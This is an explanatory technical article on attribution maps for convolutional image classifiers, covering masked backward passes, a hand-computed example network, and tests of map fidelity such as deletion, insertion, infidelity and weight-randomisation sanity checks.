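# Masked backward passes for explaining convolutional networks: methods, cost and fidelity

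## How a backward pass produces a map of pixel contributions

A masked backward pass explains an output that a neural network has computed from an image. It produces an attribution map, a grid that gives each pixel's contribution to the output. Like the standard procedure for computing a network's derivatives, it works backwards from the output to the image, but it multiplies some of the intermediate quantities by extra factors, so that parts of the network count for less or drop out. Some methods set these factors by a rule, and others search for new ones for every image. All of them rely on the fact that, for any single image, the most common image networks reduce to a linear function of the pixels.

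### The network and its two passes

A convolutional network is a neural network for grid-shaped data such as images. Its main component is the filter, a small set of weights (three by three, say) that slides over the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and usually adds a constant called the bias. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. The resulting grid of responses is a channel, and one position in one channel is a unit. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and the next layer's filters slide over those channels. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids, so later channels have a lower resolution than the image (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

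A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each filter. This non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a unit's real-valued output from its on-off state, which is 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. This on-off state is the unit's gate for a given image.

The last layer gives each class a raw score, the logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods mostly explain the logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses it as the output for multi-class problems. The probability is a poor target because it flattens out near 1, so its derivatives shrink towards zero when the classifier is most certain. Baehrens and colleagues recognised this problem in their 2010 work on probabilistic models, which *Measuring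 and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) discusses.

The forward pass computes the logits from the image, layer by layer. The backward pass applies the chain rule in the opposite direction, starting with the number 1 at the chosen logit and carrying a signal back through the layers to the pixels. The signal at each unit is the derivative of the logit with respect to that unit's output. A convolution sends the signal back through the same weights it used in the forward pass, and a ReLU multiplies the signal by its gate. The signals that reach the pixels form the gradient, which lists the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel value. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but an explanation leaves them unchanged. In the early 2010s, Simonyan and colleagues proposed displaying the size of the gradient at each pixel as a picture, usually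 called a saliency map.

### One image, one linear function

Suppose for now that the network has no biases. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, write a layer with weight matrix W_l and input h_{l−1} as

h_l = ReLU(W_l h_{l−1}) = D_l W_l h_{l−1} = Ŵ_l h_{l−1},

where D_l is a diagonal matrix with the layer's gates, ones and zeros, along its diagonal. Once the image is fixed, so are the gates, and the ReLU does nothing except delete some rows of W_l. The matrix that remains is Ŵ_l. Stacking L layers and ending with the weights w of the chosen logit gives

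y = w·(Ŵ_L … Ŵ_2 Ŵ_1) x.

The output has the form y = c·x, with one coefficient for each pixel. The gradient of c·x is c, so the gradient of the network at this image is exactly the product w·(Ŵ_L … Ŵ_1). Convolution and max pooling fit this form because both can be written as matrices. A convolution's matrix has the filter's weights repeated along its rows and zeros elsewhere. Max pooling keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values, so for a fixed image its matrix selects those values.

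The linear function holds only near the image that produced it. A large enough change to the pixels flips some gates and changes the matrix product, so the space of all images is divided into regions with one linear function each. The derivative may not exist on the border between regions, since a ReLU has a kink at zero. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) raises this as a formal objection to gradient methods, though in practice software assigns the derivative a value at the kink. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) show in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that the gradient equals the matrix product for ReLU and max pooling, but not for smooth activations or attention layers, where the gradient has additional terms from the way the gates vary with the input.

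If y = c·x, the natural share of pixel i in the output is c_i x_i. The map of these products is called gradient × input, which *Sparks of Explainability* traces to Shrikumar and colleagues. The gradient alone measures how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed. The products add up to the output, a property called completeness, which is also one test of whether a map is faithful. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves it without matrices. A ReLU network without biases scales with its input, f(kx) = k f(x) for positive k, because doubling every pixel doubles the value of every unit and leaves every gate unchanged. Differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x).

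Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives any pixel with value 0 a score of 0, whatever its gradient. If 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The multiplication can also copy a sharp edge from the photograph into the map where the gradient has no edge, which makes the map look more convincing than it is.

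### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network takes two pixels as input and has two hidden layers and no biases. It has no convolutions, but its gates and signals follow the same rules as in a convolutional network. The first layer computes a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and c = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The second layer computes p = ReLU(2a − b + c) and q = ReLU(b − a), and the output is y = 3p − 2q. The image is x = (2, 1).

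| Unit | Sum before ReLU | Output | Gate | Signal arriving | Signal after gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| c | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| q | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The forward pass ends with y = 3·1 − 2·1 = 1. The backward pass begins with the output weights, 3 at p and −2 at q. Unit a feeds p with weight 2 and q with weight −1, so it receives 3·2 + (−2)·(−1) = 8. Unit b receives 3·(−1) + (−2)·1 = −5. Unit c receives 3, but its gate is 0, so the signal stops. Pixel 1 feeds both a and b with weight 1 and gets 8 − 5 = 3. Pixel 2 reaches the output only through b and gets −5. The gradient is therefore (3, −5). Multiplying it by the pixel values gives the map (6, −5), whose entries sum to the output, 1.

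Ŵ₁ has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The last row is zero because the gate of c is closed. Multiplying by the second layer gives p = x₁ − x₂ and q = x₂, so y = 3x₁ − 5x₂. This formula holds for every image with x₁ > x₂ > 0.

The same sum can also be organised by path. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) gives the general form, in which the gradient at a pixel is a sum over all routes from that pixel to the output, and each route contributes the product of its weights and gates. Pixel 1 has four open routes here. Those through a contribute 6 (via p) and 2 (via q), and those through b contribute −3 (via p) and −2 (via q). These largely cancel, leaving a total of 3. A real network has far too many routes to list, and a modest score can be the sum of very large positive and negative contributions.

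### Biases, batch normalisation and skip connections

Real networks have biases, and then gradient × input no longer adds up to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret repair the sum by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, the scaling argument applies to it, and the result is

y = ∇ₓy·x + Σ ∇_b y·b,

with the sum running over all biases in the network. They name the two parts together the full gradient. Give unit p in the small network a bias of 1. Its output rises from 1 to 2 and y rises from 1 to 4. No gate changes, so the pixel map is still (6, −5) with a sum of 1. The missing 3 is the signal at p, which is 3, times the bias.

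The example also shows how much a pixel map can miss, since the bias quadrupled the output without changing the map. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can in general both depend only on the linear function that applies in the input's region and carry enough information to recover the output. Within one region, the network is a linear function with a constant, which takes D + 1 numbers to describe for D pixels, and a map has only D. They propose displaying the bias terms as well. A filter's bias acts at every position of its channel, so its contributions form a grid that one can enlarge to the size of the image and add to the pixel map. Their method, FullGrad, first takes absolute values and rescales each grid, so the result no longer sums exactly to the output.

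The same theory covers batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales each channel to a standard range. After training, its averages are fixed, so the layer is just a multiplication and an addition, and Ruiz and colleagues fold it into the convolution before it by changing that convolution's weights and bias. This moves the stored averages into the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, so the bias part of the sum may be large in a network with batch normalisation.

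A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, as in the residual networks (ResNets) that are standard for image classification. The layer's output is then h_l = ReLU(W_l h_{l−1}) + h_{l−1}, which Ruiz and colleagues write as (Ŵ_l + I) h_{l−1}, where I is the identity matrix. In the backward pass, one copy of the signal goes through the layer's weights and gates, and another bypasses them unchanged.

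### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

On photographs and full-sized networks, the gradient is usually hard to interpret. High scores tend to gather roughly where the object is, but they also speckle the background, and neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs. The arithmetic is correct, so the speckle must have another cause. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the network does rely on scattered pixels.

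Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested that idea with pixels that could not matter. They overwrote the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values, and trained a network on the result. Accuracy hardly dropped, but the gradient was still nonzero on the patch. Their explanation is that a ReLU passes any positive sum, whether or not it is relevant to the class, so background features stay in the computation and the backward signal reaches them. In a second experiment, on 100 images with hand-marked objects, they switched off intermediate units belonging either to the object or to the background. Switching off object units hurt the correct class much more, yet the feature maps appeared to keep both kinds about equally often. They judged this by eye and left the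 counting to future work. They also caution that irrelevant features may not account for all of the noise.

The patch experiment is good evidence that a pixel can have a high gradient without being relevant to the class. It does not show that the gradient is wrong, since changing a patch pixel would move the logit slightly. Ruiz and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the matrix product computes everything the last layer encodes, including both the discriminative features and what they call nuisance.

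The main rival explanation is that the gates change abruptly. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivative at a single pixel as they added noise to the whole image. The derivative varied widely, even though the noise was too faint for a person to notice and did not change the predicted class. The small network behaves the same way at the border x₁ = x₂. At (2, 1.9) the gradient is (3, −5). At (2, 2.1) the gate of c has opened and that of p has closed, and the gradient is (0, −2). The map changes from (6, −9.5) to (0, −4.2), so pixel 1 loses its entire score, although the output only falls from −3.5 to −4.2.

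Depth makes this worse, at least before training. Balduzzi and colleagues studied networks with random weights, using pairs of inputs where each input turns on half of each layer's units and a quarter are on for both. Each layer therefore keeps only half of one input's open routes open for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L with the number of layers L. For 24 layers, that is about one in seventeen million. With skip connections, batch normalisation and a rescaling of the layers, the correlation falls only as 1/√L. The proofs cover fully connected networks at initialisation, and the researchers expect the effect to weaken during training. The proofs also concern gradients at different inputs, so they explain why a map is unstable more directly than why a single map is speckled.

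Some of the speckle is unrelated to what the network has learned. Many convolutions move their filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so different pixels are multiplied by different sets of weights. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 slides with stride 2 over a uniform 16 × 16 image, and every fourth pixel of the resulting gradient is −1, in a regular pattern. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured fine-grained variation in the gradients of a ResNet50, a common 50-layer residual network, and found a jump at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced it. After the fine detail was filtered out, the gradient predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the original.

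In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) come closer to the view that the noise is real. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU on three image collections, and the gradients became steadily noisier as the activation approached the true ReLU. They argue that the noise reflects sharp transitions in the function the network computes, and that a map smoothed afterwards describes a different, smoother network. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) add that differentiation itself exaggerates rapid variation, giving twice the weight to a component of the function that oscillates twice as fast.

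Even a linear model can give a large weight, and therefore a strong score, to a pixel that has no information about the answer by itself. Suppose pixel 1 holds the quantity of interest plus some interference, and pixel 2 holds only the interference. The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting pixel 2 cancels the interference. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that, in general, distractors like this interference largely determine the direction of the weights.

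These accounts are compatible, and several probably hold, but the remedy depends on which ones apply. If irrelevant features pass the gates, the backward pass should block more of them. If the gates flip too easily, one can soften them or average the gradient over many slightly altered images.

### Masking the signal, the units or the image

A backward mask is a factor applied to the signal at a unit or a whole channel during the backward pass only. The masked rule multiplies the arriving signal by the gate, as the plain rule does, and also by a number m, usually between 0 and 1. When m = 1 everywhere, the result is the ordinary gradient. Some methods instead replace the gate with another factor, which is the same kind of intervention. For a convolutional layer, the mask may hold one number per channel or one per unit; Ruiz and colleagues use one per unit. The mask acts after the forward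 pass has finished, so it does not change the logit, the predicted class or any of the recorded gates.

Two other operations are also called masking. Perturbation methods mask the image by replacing some pixels with a reference value, such as black or a blur, then run the network forward again and record the change. Activation masking sets intermediate units to zero in the forward pass and lets the later layers recompute, as Kim and colleagues did in their test of object and background features. Both operations change the prediction and can flip gates in later layers.

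In the small network, masking a unit in the backward pass, zeroing it in the forward pass and blacking out a pixel have different effects. A backward mask of 0 on unit b leaves the output at 1, but the only signal that reaches the pixels is the 8 through a, so the map becomes (16, 0). Its sum is 16 because the mask removes b's share, which was its signal times its output, −5 · 3 = −15. Setting b to zero in the forward pass instead raises p to 4, lowers the sum at q to −2 so that its gate closes, and changes the output to 12. If b is left alone and pixel 1 is blacked out, the image becomes (0, 1). The gates of a and p then close, the gate of c opens, and the output falls from 1 to −2. This is a drop of 3, whereas the unmasked map gave pixel 1 a score of 6.

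The gap between 16 and 12 comes entirely from unit q. The backward mask keeps the gate of q open, as it was for the original image, and so includes a value of −2 at q, which a ReLU would set to zero. A masked backward pass thus describes a linear function built from the network's weights and gates, but the network may not compute that function for any image.

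## What makes a map faithful, and how that is tested

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is agreement between an attribution map and what the network computes. In the small network, a backward mask produced the map (16, 0), which accurately describes a linear function, but the network's output for that image is 1. This mismatch can't be detected from the map alone. People tend to judge a map by whether it looks sensible, but a map can look sensible without depending on the network at all.

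*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter needs no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled the maps. Some edges even fell on parts of the object that seem relevant to the class. A viewer who expects a network to recognise a bird by its beak will take an edge along the beak as confirmation.

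A faithful map need not outline the object. A network may recognise a class by its usual background, and a faithful map then highlights the background. Ruiz and colleagues avoid human annotations in their evaluation because the pixels that people find discriminative may not be the ones the network relies on. For example, earlier research cited in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that convolutional networks are more sensitive to texture than to shape, so a network can classify the shape of a cat filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Many attribution methods nevertheless highlight contours.

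### Removing a pixel from the worked network

The most direct check is to remove a pixel and see how the output changes. In the worked network, for the image (2, 1), setting pixel 1 to zero lowered the output from 1 to −2, so pixel 1 has an effect of +3. Setting pixel 2 to zero instead gives a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0, so p = 2 and q = 0. The output rises from 1 to 6, so pixel 2 has an effect of −5.

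These effects add up to −2, although the output is 1. Gradient × input gives (6, −5), which adds up to 1 but overstates the effect of removing pixel 1. The methods disagree on pixel 1 because removing it flips gates. As pixel 1 fades from 2 to 1, the output falls steadily from 1 to −2, following y = 3x₁ − 5x₂. Below 1, the gate of p closes, that of c opens, and the output stays at −2. Gradient × input instead extends the initial slope to zero. Removing pixel 2 flips no gate until the pixel reaches zero, so both methods give −5 for it.

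The result also depends on the replacement value. Common references listed by Sarpong and Commey include an all-zero input, the average of the data, a training example and a blurred image. Suppose the reference is a uniform grey of 1.5, the average brightness of this image. Changing pixel 1 to 1.5 lowers the output to −0.5, an effect of +1.5. Changing pixel 2 to 1.5 lowers it to −1.5, an effect of +2.5. Pixel 2 now has a positive effect because it is darker than the grey, and brightening it lowers the output for the class.

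### Completeness

With a reference image x′, completeness requires the scores φ_i to satisfy

Σ φ_i = f(x) − f(x′).

For a black reference, the worked network has f(x′) = 0 and the scores must sum to 1. For the grey reference, f(x′) = −3 and the scores must sum to 4. The effects 1.5 and 2.5 sum to 4 because every image involved lies in the same linear region or on its border. Completeness and removal tests can therefore agree for one reference and disagree for another.

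Sarpong and Commey value completeness because a proof of it holds for every network and data set, so no benchmark result can contradict it. But completeness fixes only the sum of the map's values, not how they are distributed over the pixels. The maps (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1001, −1000) all sum to 1, so all three are complete for the black reference. Completeness is also easily lost after the map is computed, because rescaling the map or displaying only absolute values can change the sum.

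### Insertion, deletion and negative evidence

The insertion score, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018 with their method RISE, tests the ranking of the pixels. It begins with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order, highest-scored first. After each step, the network computes the probability of the target class c. If x_t is the image after restoring a fraction t of the pixels, the score is the area under the resulting curve:

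insertion = ∫₀¹ P_c(x_t) dt.

A high insertion score means adding the top-ranked pixels quickly makes the class probable. The deletion score starts with the original image and removes the highest-scored pixels first, so a faithful map should give a small area under the class-probability curve.

One can draw the same curve for the worked network, using the raw output and a black reference. Restoring pixel 1 first takes the output from 0 to 6 and then to 1, and the area under the straight lines joining these points is 3.25. Restoring pixel 2 first takes the output from 0 to −2 and then to 1, which gives an area of −0.75. Any map that ranks pixel 1 higher gets 3.25, whether its scores are (6, −5) or (0.02, 0.01), because the test uses only the order of the scores. Their signs still matter because they affect that order. The gradient (3, −5) ranks pixel 1 first, but its absolute values rank pixel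 2 first and get the worse score of −0.75.

The target's softmax probability is also ambiguous because it depends on the logits of all classes, so a pixel can raise it merely by lowering another class's logit. The choice of target matters too. The original insertion test explained the class with the highest probability, while Ruiz and colleagues explain the labelled class, which is harder because the network may initially give it a low probability.

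The insertion score restores pixels with negative scores last and is a weak test of whether those negative scores are correct. Ruiz and colleagues therefore add a complementary insertion score for images with several labelled classes. It restores the lowest-scored pixels first and measures the area under the probability curves of the other classes in the image. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a good map for the dog should assign negative scores to the cat, and restoring those pixels should quickly make "cat" probable. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has one label per image, so they compute this score only on PASCAL VOC, whose images can have several.

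The complementary score assumes that evidence for the cat counts against the dog. This holds for the dog's probability under a softmax, but not necessarily for its logit, which is usually what the map explains. A map that correctly gives the cat pixels zero can therefore score lower than one that gives them negative values. The test also misses negative evidence that belongs to no labelled class, such as an indoor background that makes "sheep" less likely.

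### Infidelity

Infidelity takes the size of the scores into account. It removes a random set S of pixels and compares the sum of their scores with the actual fall in the output:

infidelity = average over S of (Σ_{i in S} φ_i − [f(x) − f(x without S)])².

This version of the measure applies to maps of contributions. For maps of sensitivities, such as the plain gradient, one first multiplies each score by the change in its pixel. Lower values are better, and zero means that the map predicts the effect of every removal exactly.

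The worked network has three possible removals: pixel 1, pixel 2 or both. The output falls by 3, −5 and 1 respectively. Gradient × input predicts 6, −5 and 1, so its squared errors are 9, 0 and 0, which average 3. The table compares this map with four others, all with black as the reference.

| Map | Scores | Sum (should be 1) | Insertion area | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (6, −5) | 1 | 3.25 | 3 |
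| Single-pixel removal effects | (3, −5) | −2 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Effects averaged over both orders of insertion | (4.5, −3.5) | 1 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| Best possible infidelity | (4, −4) | 0 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Whole output assigned to pixel 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.75 | 15 |

No map reaches zero infidelity, because no pair of numbers can match all three removals. The map with the lowest infidelity is not complete. The third map, which uses the Shapley value from game theory, is complete but has slightly higher infidelity. Insertion gives the first four maps the same score. The infidelity ranking also depends on the choice of removals. With only single-pixel removals, the second map would have zero infidelity. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which pixels the test removed, how many at a time and what replaced them.

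Faithfulness correlation is a related measure that uses the correlation between the summed scores and the fall in the output, rather than the squared error between them. It does not penalise a map whose scores have the right proportions but the wrong scale, which is true of many published maps after normalisation.

### Altered images lie outside the training data

All the removal tests run the network on images unlike its training images, such as a photograph with black patches. The output may fall because the image is unusual rather than because evidence for the class is missing. A black patch can also add evidence, for instance by creating an edge or resembling a dark object.

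Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show how much the replacement value can matter. They look for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the predicted class when a masking value covers the rest of the image. They tried several masking values on a photograph of an ibex, using the network EfficientNet-V2. Each value led to a different set of pixels, and none of these sets overlapped the animal, yet the network classified every resulting image as an ibex. Part of the evidence may therefore have come from the mask. To test this, they pasted such sets onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. No masking value was consistently best across three networks and three collections of photographs.

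The simplest remedy is to change the replacement. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, substitute patches from a blurred copy of the image, which keep the colours but lose the texture. The resulting images are less obvious outliers, but they still contain any evidence that the colours provide. A generative model can instead fill the gap with plausible content, but the result then depends on what the model generates.

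Another remedy is to retrain the network. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, one computes a map for every image, replaces the highest-scored pixels throughout the training and test sets, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information about the class. Because the new network was trained on images with such gaps, their unfamiliarity alone should not reduce its accuracy. Testing several methods at several removal fractions requires training many networks, which takes a lot of computation.

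Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network relies only on the first. A faithful map highlights the first pixel, but after its removal the new network can learn to use the second without losing accuracy. The map then fails the test because the data are redundant, even though it described the original network correctly. The shape of the removed area can also mislead the test, because if the gap traces the outline of the object, the new network can recognise the class from the gap. Training a single network on photographs with random patches missing takes less computation and prepares it for later deletions, but the scores then describe that network and may not apply to one trained on intact photographs.

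ConvAD, an algorithm by Chanchal and colleagues, needs no replacement value for masked pixels. It tracks the masked area through the layers of a convolutional network, computes the fraction of each unit's inputs that are still visible, and sets the unit to zero if that fraction does not exceed a threshold. The researchers prove that the modified network gives the same output as the original when nothing is masked, which LayerMask, an earlier method with the same aim, does not guarantee. Using 150 images from each of three collections, they report that ConvAD's pixel sets are on average 30–40% more robust to a change of background than those from other approaches.

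The proof covers only the unmasked image. When part of the image is masked, the zeroed units may still form a combination that later layers did not receive in training, so the problem may only move inside the network. Chanchal and colleagues also acknowledge leakage, which occurs when a filter covers both masked and visible pixels. Unit b in the worked network shows this because it adds both pixels, so switching it off removes some of the influence of each. Scattered masks, such as those that remove single pixels all over an image, make leakage worse.

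### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that alters the network instead of the image. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. They ran this parameter-randomisation test in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the last layer, then the last two, and so on down to the first. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. At each stage they compared the new map with the original.

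A companion test randomises the data by shuffling the training labels. A network trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels did no better than chance on new images. A map that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one therefore cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels.

The experiments used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet and then randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared maps using the rank correlation of the scores, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.

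The gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which sums the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which also blocks negative signals at every ReLU, did not change in the parameter test. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. For a network trained on random labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

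Gradient × input gave a mixed result, as did integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between a reference and the image before multiplying. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the persistent outline to the multiplication, which leaves the structure of the image visible even when the gradient is random.

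Reversing the signs of the worked network's output weights, from (3, −2) to (−3, 2), changes the map from (6, −5) to (−6, 5). Evidence for the class becomes evidence against it, but a display of absolute values is the same for both maps.

A network's architecture can also produce recognisable outlines in a map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU gates are open. In a uniform area the gates are all alike, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge the pattern of gates changes and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore traces edges even when the filter is random.

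### The dispute over the randomisation test

Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascading test in 2020 and found that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomised. The main finding held after the correction. Guided backpropagation still gave the same map when the last layer, which decides between the classes, was randomised, and most of the other modified backward rules they tested also failed. Ruiz and colleagues later randomised only the last layer of two standard networks and measured a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new maps of guided backpropagation. The correlation for Guided Grad-CAM was between 0.25 and 0.45, so the 2018 conclusion that its maps did not change at all was too strong.

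Binder and colleagues summarise several replies from researchers who questioned what a failure means. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if one keeps the signs, which agrees with the signed correlations Adebayo and colleagues reported. Yona and Greenfeld found that some methods fail because of the choice of task, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same method can do well or badly depending on the network and task.

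Binder and colleagues make the most detailed case against ranking methods by this test. Several of them helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of backward rules that does badly on it. They compared the test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants produced similar maps before and after randomisation, which counts against them in the randomisation test, but they clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the occlusion test.

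They trace part of this gap to the similarity measure. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance near zero, which makes the second factor tiny. A method that returns random noise every time would therefore appear to respond strongly to the weights. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so a noisy gradient method gets a good result partly because it is noisy.

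The rest of the explanation is that some information from the lower layers survives when the top of a network is randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Units with large outputs also tend to keep a large influence. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of units has outputs at least K times as large as those of another, random weights rarely let the smaller outputs contribute more. For groups with the same number of units and K = 10, their formula gives a probability of about 3%.

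Skip connections preserve even more of a network's output when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a 34-layer residual network, the logits of the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with their original values because much of the signal bypassed the layer. Since the output changed little, a faithful map should not have changed much either.

Binder and colleagues still accept the test's basic principle, that changing the parameters should normally affect the explanation. They recommend using the test only to establish whether there is an effect. They also suggest excluding pixels to which the network never responds and the part of the map that travels through skip connections, but concede that these exclusions are hard to define for networks in general. Limiting the test to detecting an effect seems fair, because a method whose map is unaffected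 by a new last layer has a serious problem, but among methods whose maps do change, a larger change does not indicate greater fidelity.

### Changing the class and mixing images

Comparing maps for two classes also tests whether a map depends on the last layer, without randomising any weights. Sixt and colleagues computed one map for an image's correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, then measured the SSIM between them. The two logits use different last-layer weights, so the maps should differ. On 200 images, one group of methods gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The same two groups appeared in the paper's parameter-randomisation test.

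Comparing maps for different classes avoids the implausible half-random network, but a method that produces random noise can pass either test because its maps differ every time. The expected difference also depends on the classes. Faithful maps for two dog breeds should overlap because the breeds share most of their evidence. Satkiewicz and colleagues report the random-class score alongside five others on 1,000 ImageNet images but leave it out when they rank methods.

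Localisation tests add a requirement about where the scores fall. The older form measures how much of the map lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. With only one object in the picture, a method that ignores the class and highlights any object can do well. Image mosaics avoid this loophole by joining photographs of several classes into a grid. The Focus score, which Satkiewicz and colleagues compute on 1,000 mosaics of ImageNet photographs, is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the tiles of the target class:

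Focus = (positive scores on target tiles) / (all positive scores).

If half the tiles in a mosaic show the target class, a method that spreads its scores evenly gets 0.5, even if it outlines the objects neatly. The score assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the tiles labelled with that class. If the network uses snow to recognise a husky, and a neighbouring tile shows a snowy mountain, a faithful map will highlight the mountain and score lower. Mosaics are also unusual images, with hard borders and several unrelated scenes.

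### Disagreement between the tests

The tests often rank methods differently. Besides the conflict between occlusion and randomisation, ROAR and the parameter test disagree. Sixt and colleagues note that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly in the ROAR experiments, both worse than removing random pixels. The parameter test, however, separates these two methods. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, also observes that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do well on other metrics despite being insensitive to the weights.

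Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They link this to a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. In their view, which of two conflicting maps is correct usually depends on which requirements one prefers.

The maps (6, −5) and (3, −5) are both correct answers to different questions about the worked network, but a map that stays the same for every class cannot explain why the network chose a particular class. The metrics are more useful for detecting such failures than for judging small differences in rank, especially when those differences depend on the reference image or the number of pixels removed.

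## Fixed rules for masking the backward signal, and why many ignore the class

The simplest backward masks follow a fixed rule, with no training or search. At each ReLU, one or two numbers determine whether the signal continues towards the pixels. A map takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as the gradient, and usually looks much cleaner than a gradient map. With several of these rules, however, the map hardly changes with the class being explained. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, the two best-known rules, have high resolution but do not discriminate between classes.

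### The rule at each ReLU

Let z be the sum entering a ReLU, h = max(0, z) its output, and R the backward signal arriving from the layers above. The rules differ in the condition for passing R on. If the condition fails, the signal becomes 0.

| Rule | R continues if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |
| RectGrad | h · R > τ, with a separate threshold τ for each layer |

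Zeiler and colleagues proposed the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, in 2011 as a method of unsupervised learning. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) then used it to show what a single unit in a trained network responds to. The method sets all the other activations in the unit's layer to zero and passes the remaining one back to the pixels, repeating three steps at each layer. It first undoes max pooling by returning each value to the position of the original maximum, which the forward pass stored in a "switch". It then applies a ReLU to the signal, because the channels of a ReLU network are never negative and Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that reconstructed channels should not be either. Finally, it convolves the result with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

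Dropping negative values makes sense when reconstructing activations. In a derivative, though, a negative value means that the unit lowers the output, so dropping it loses information. To find which parts of an image the classifier depended on, Zeiler and Fergus used a separate test, moving a grey square over the image and recording the output.

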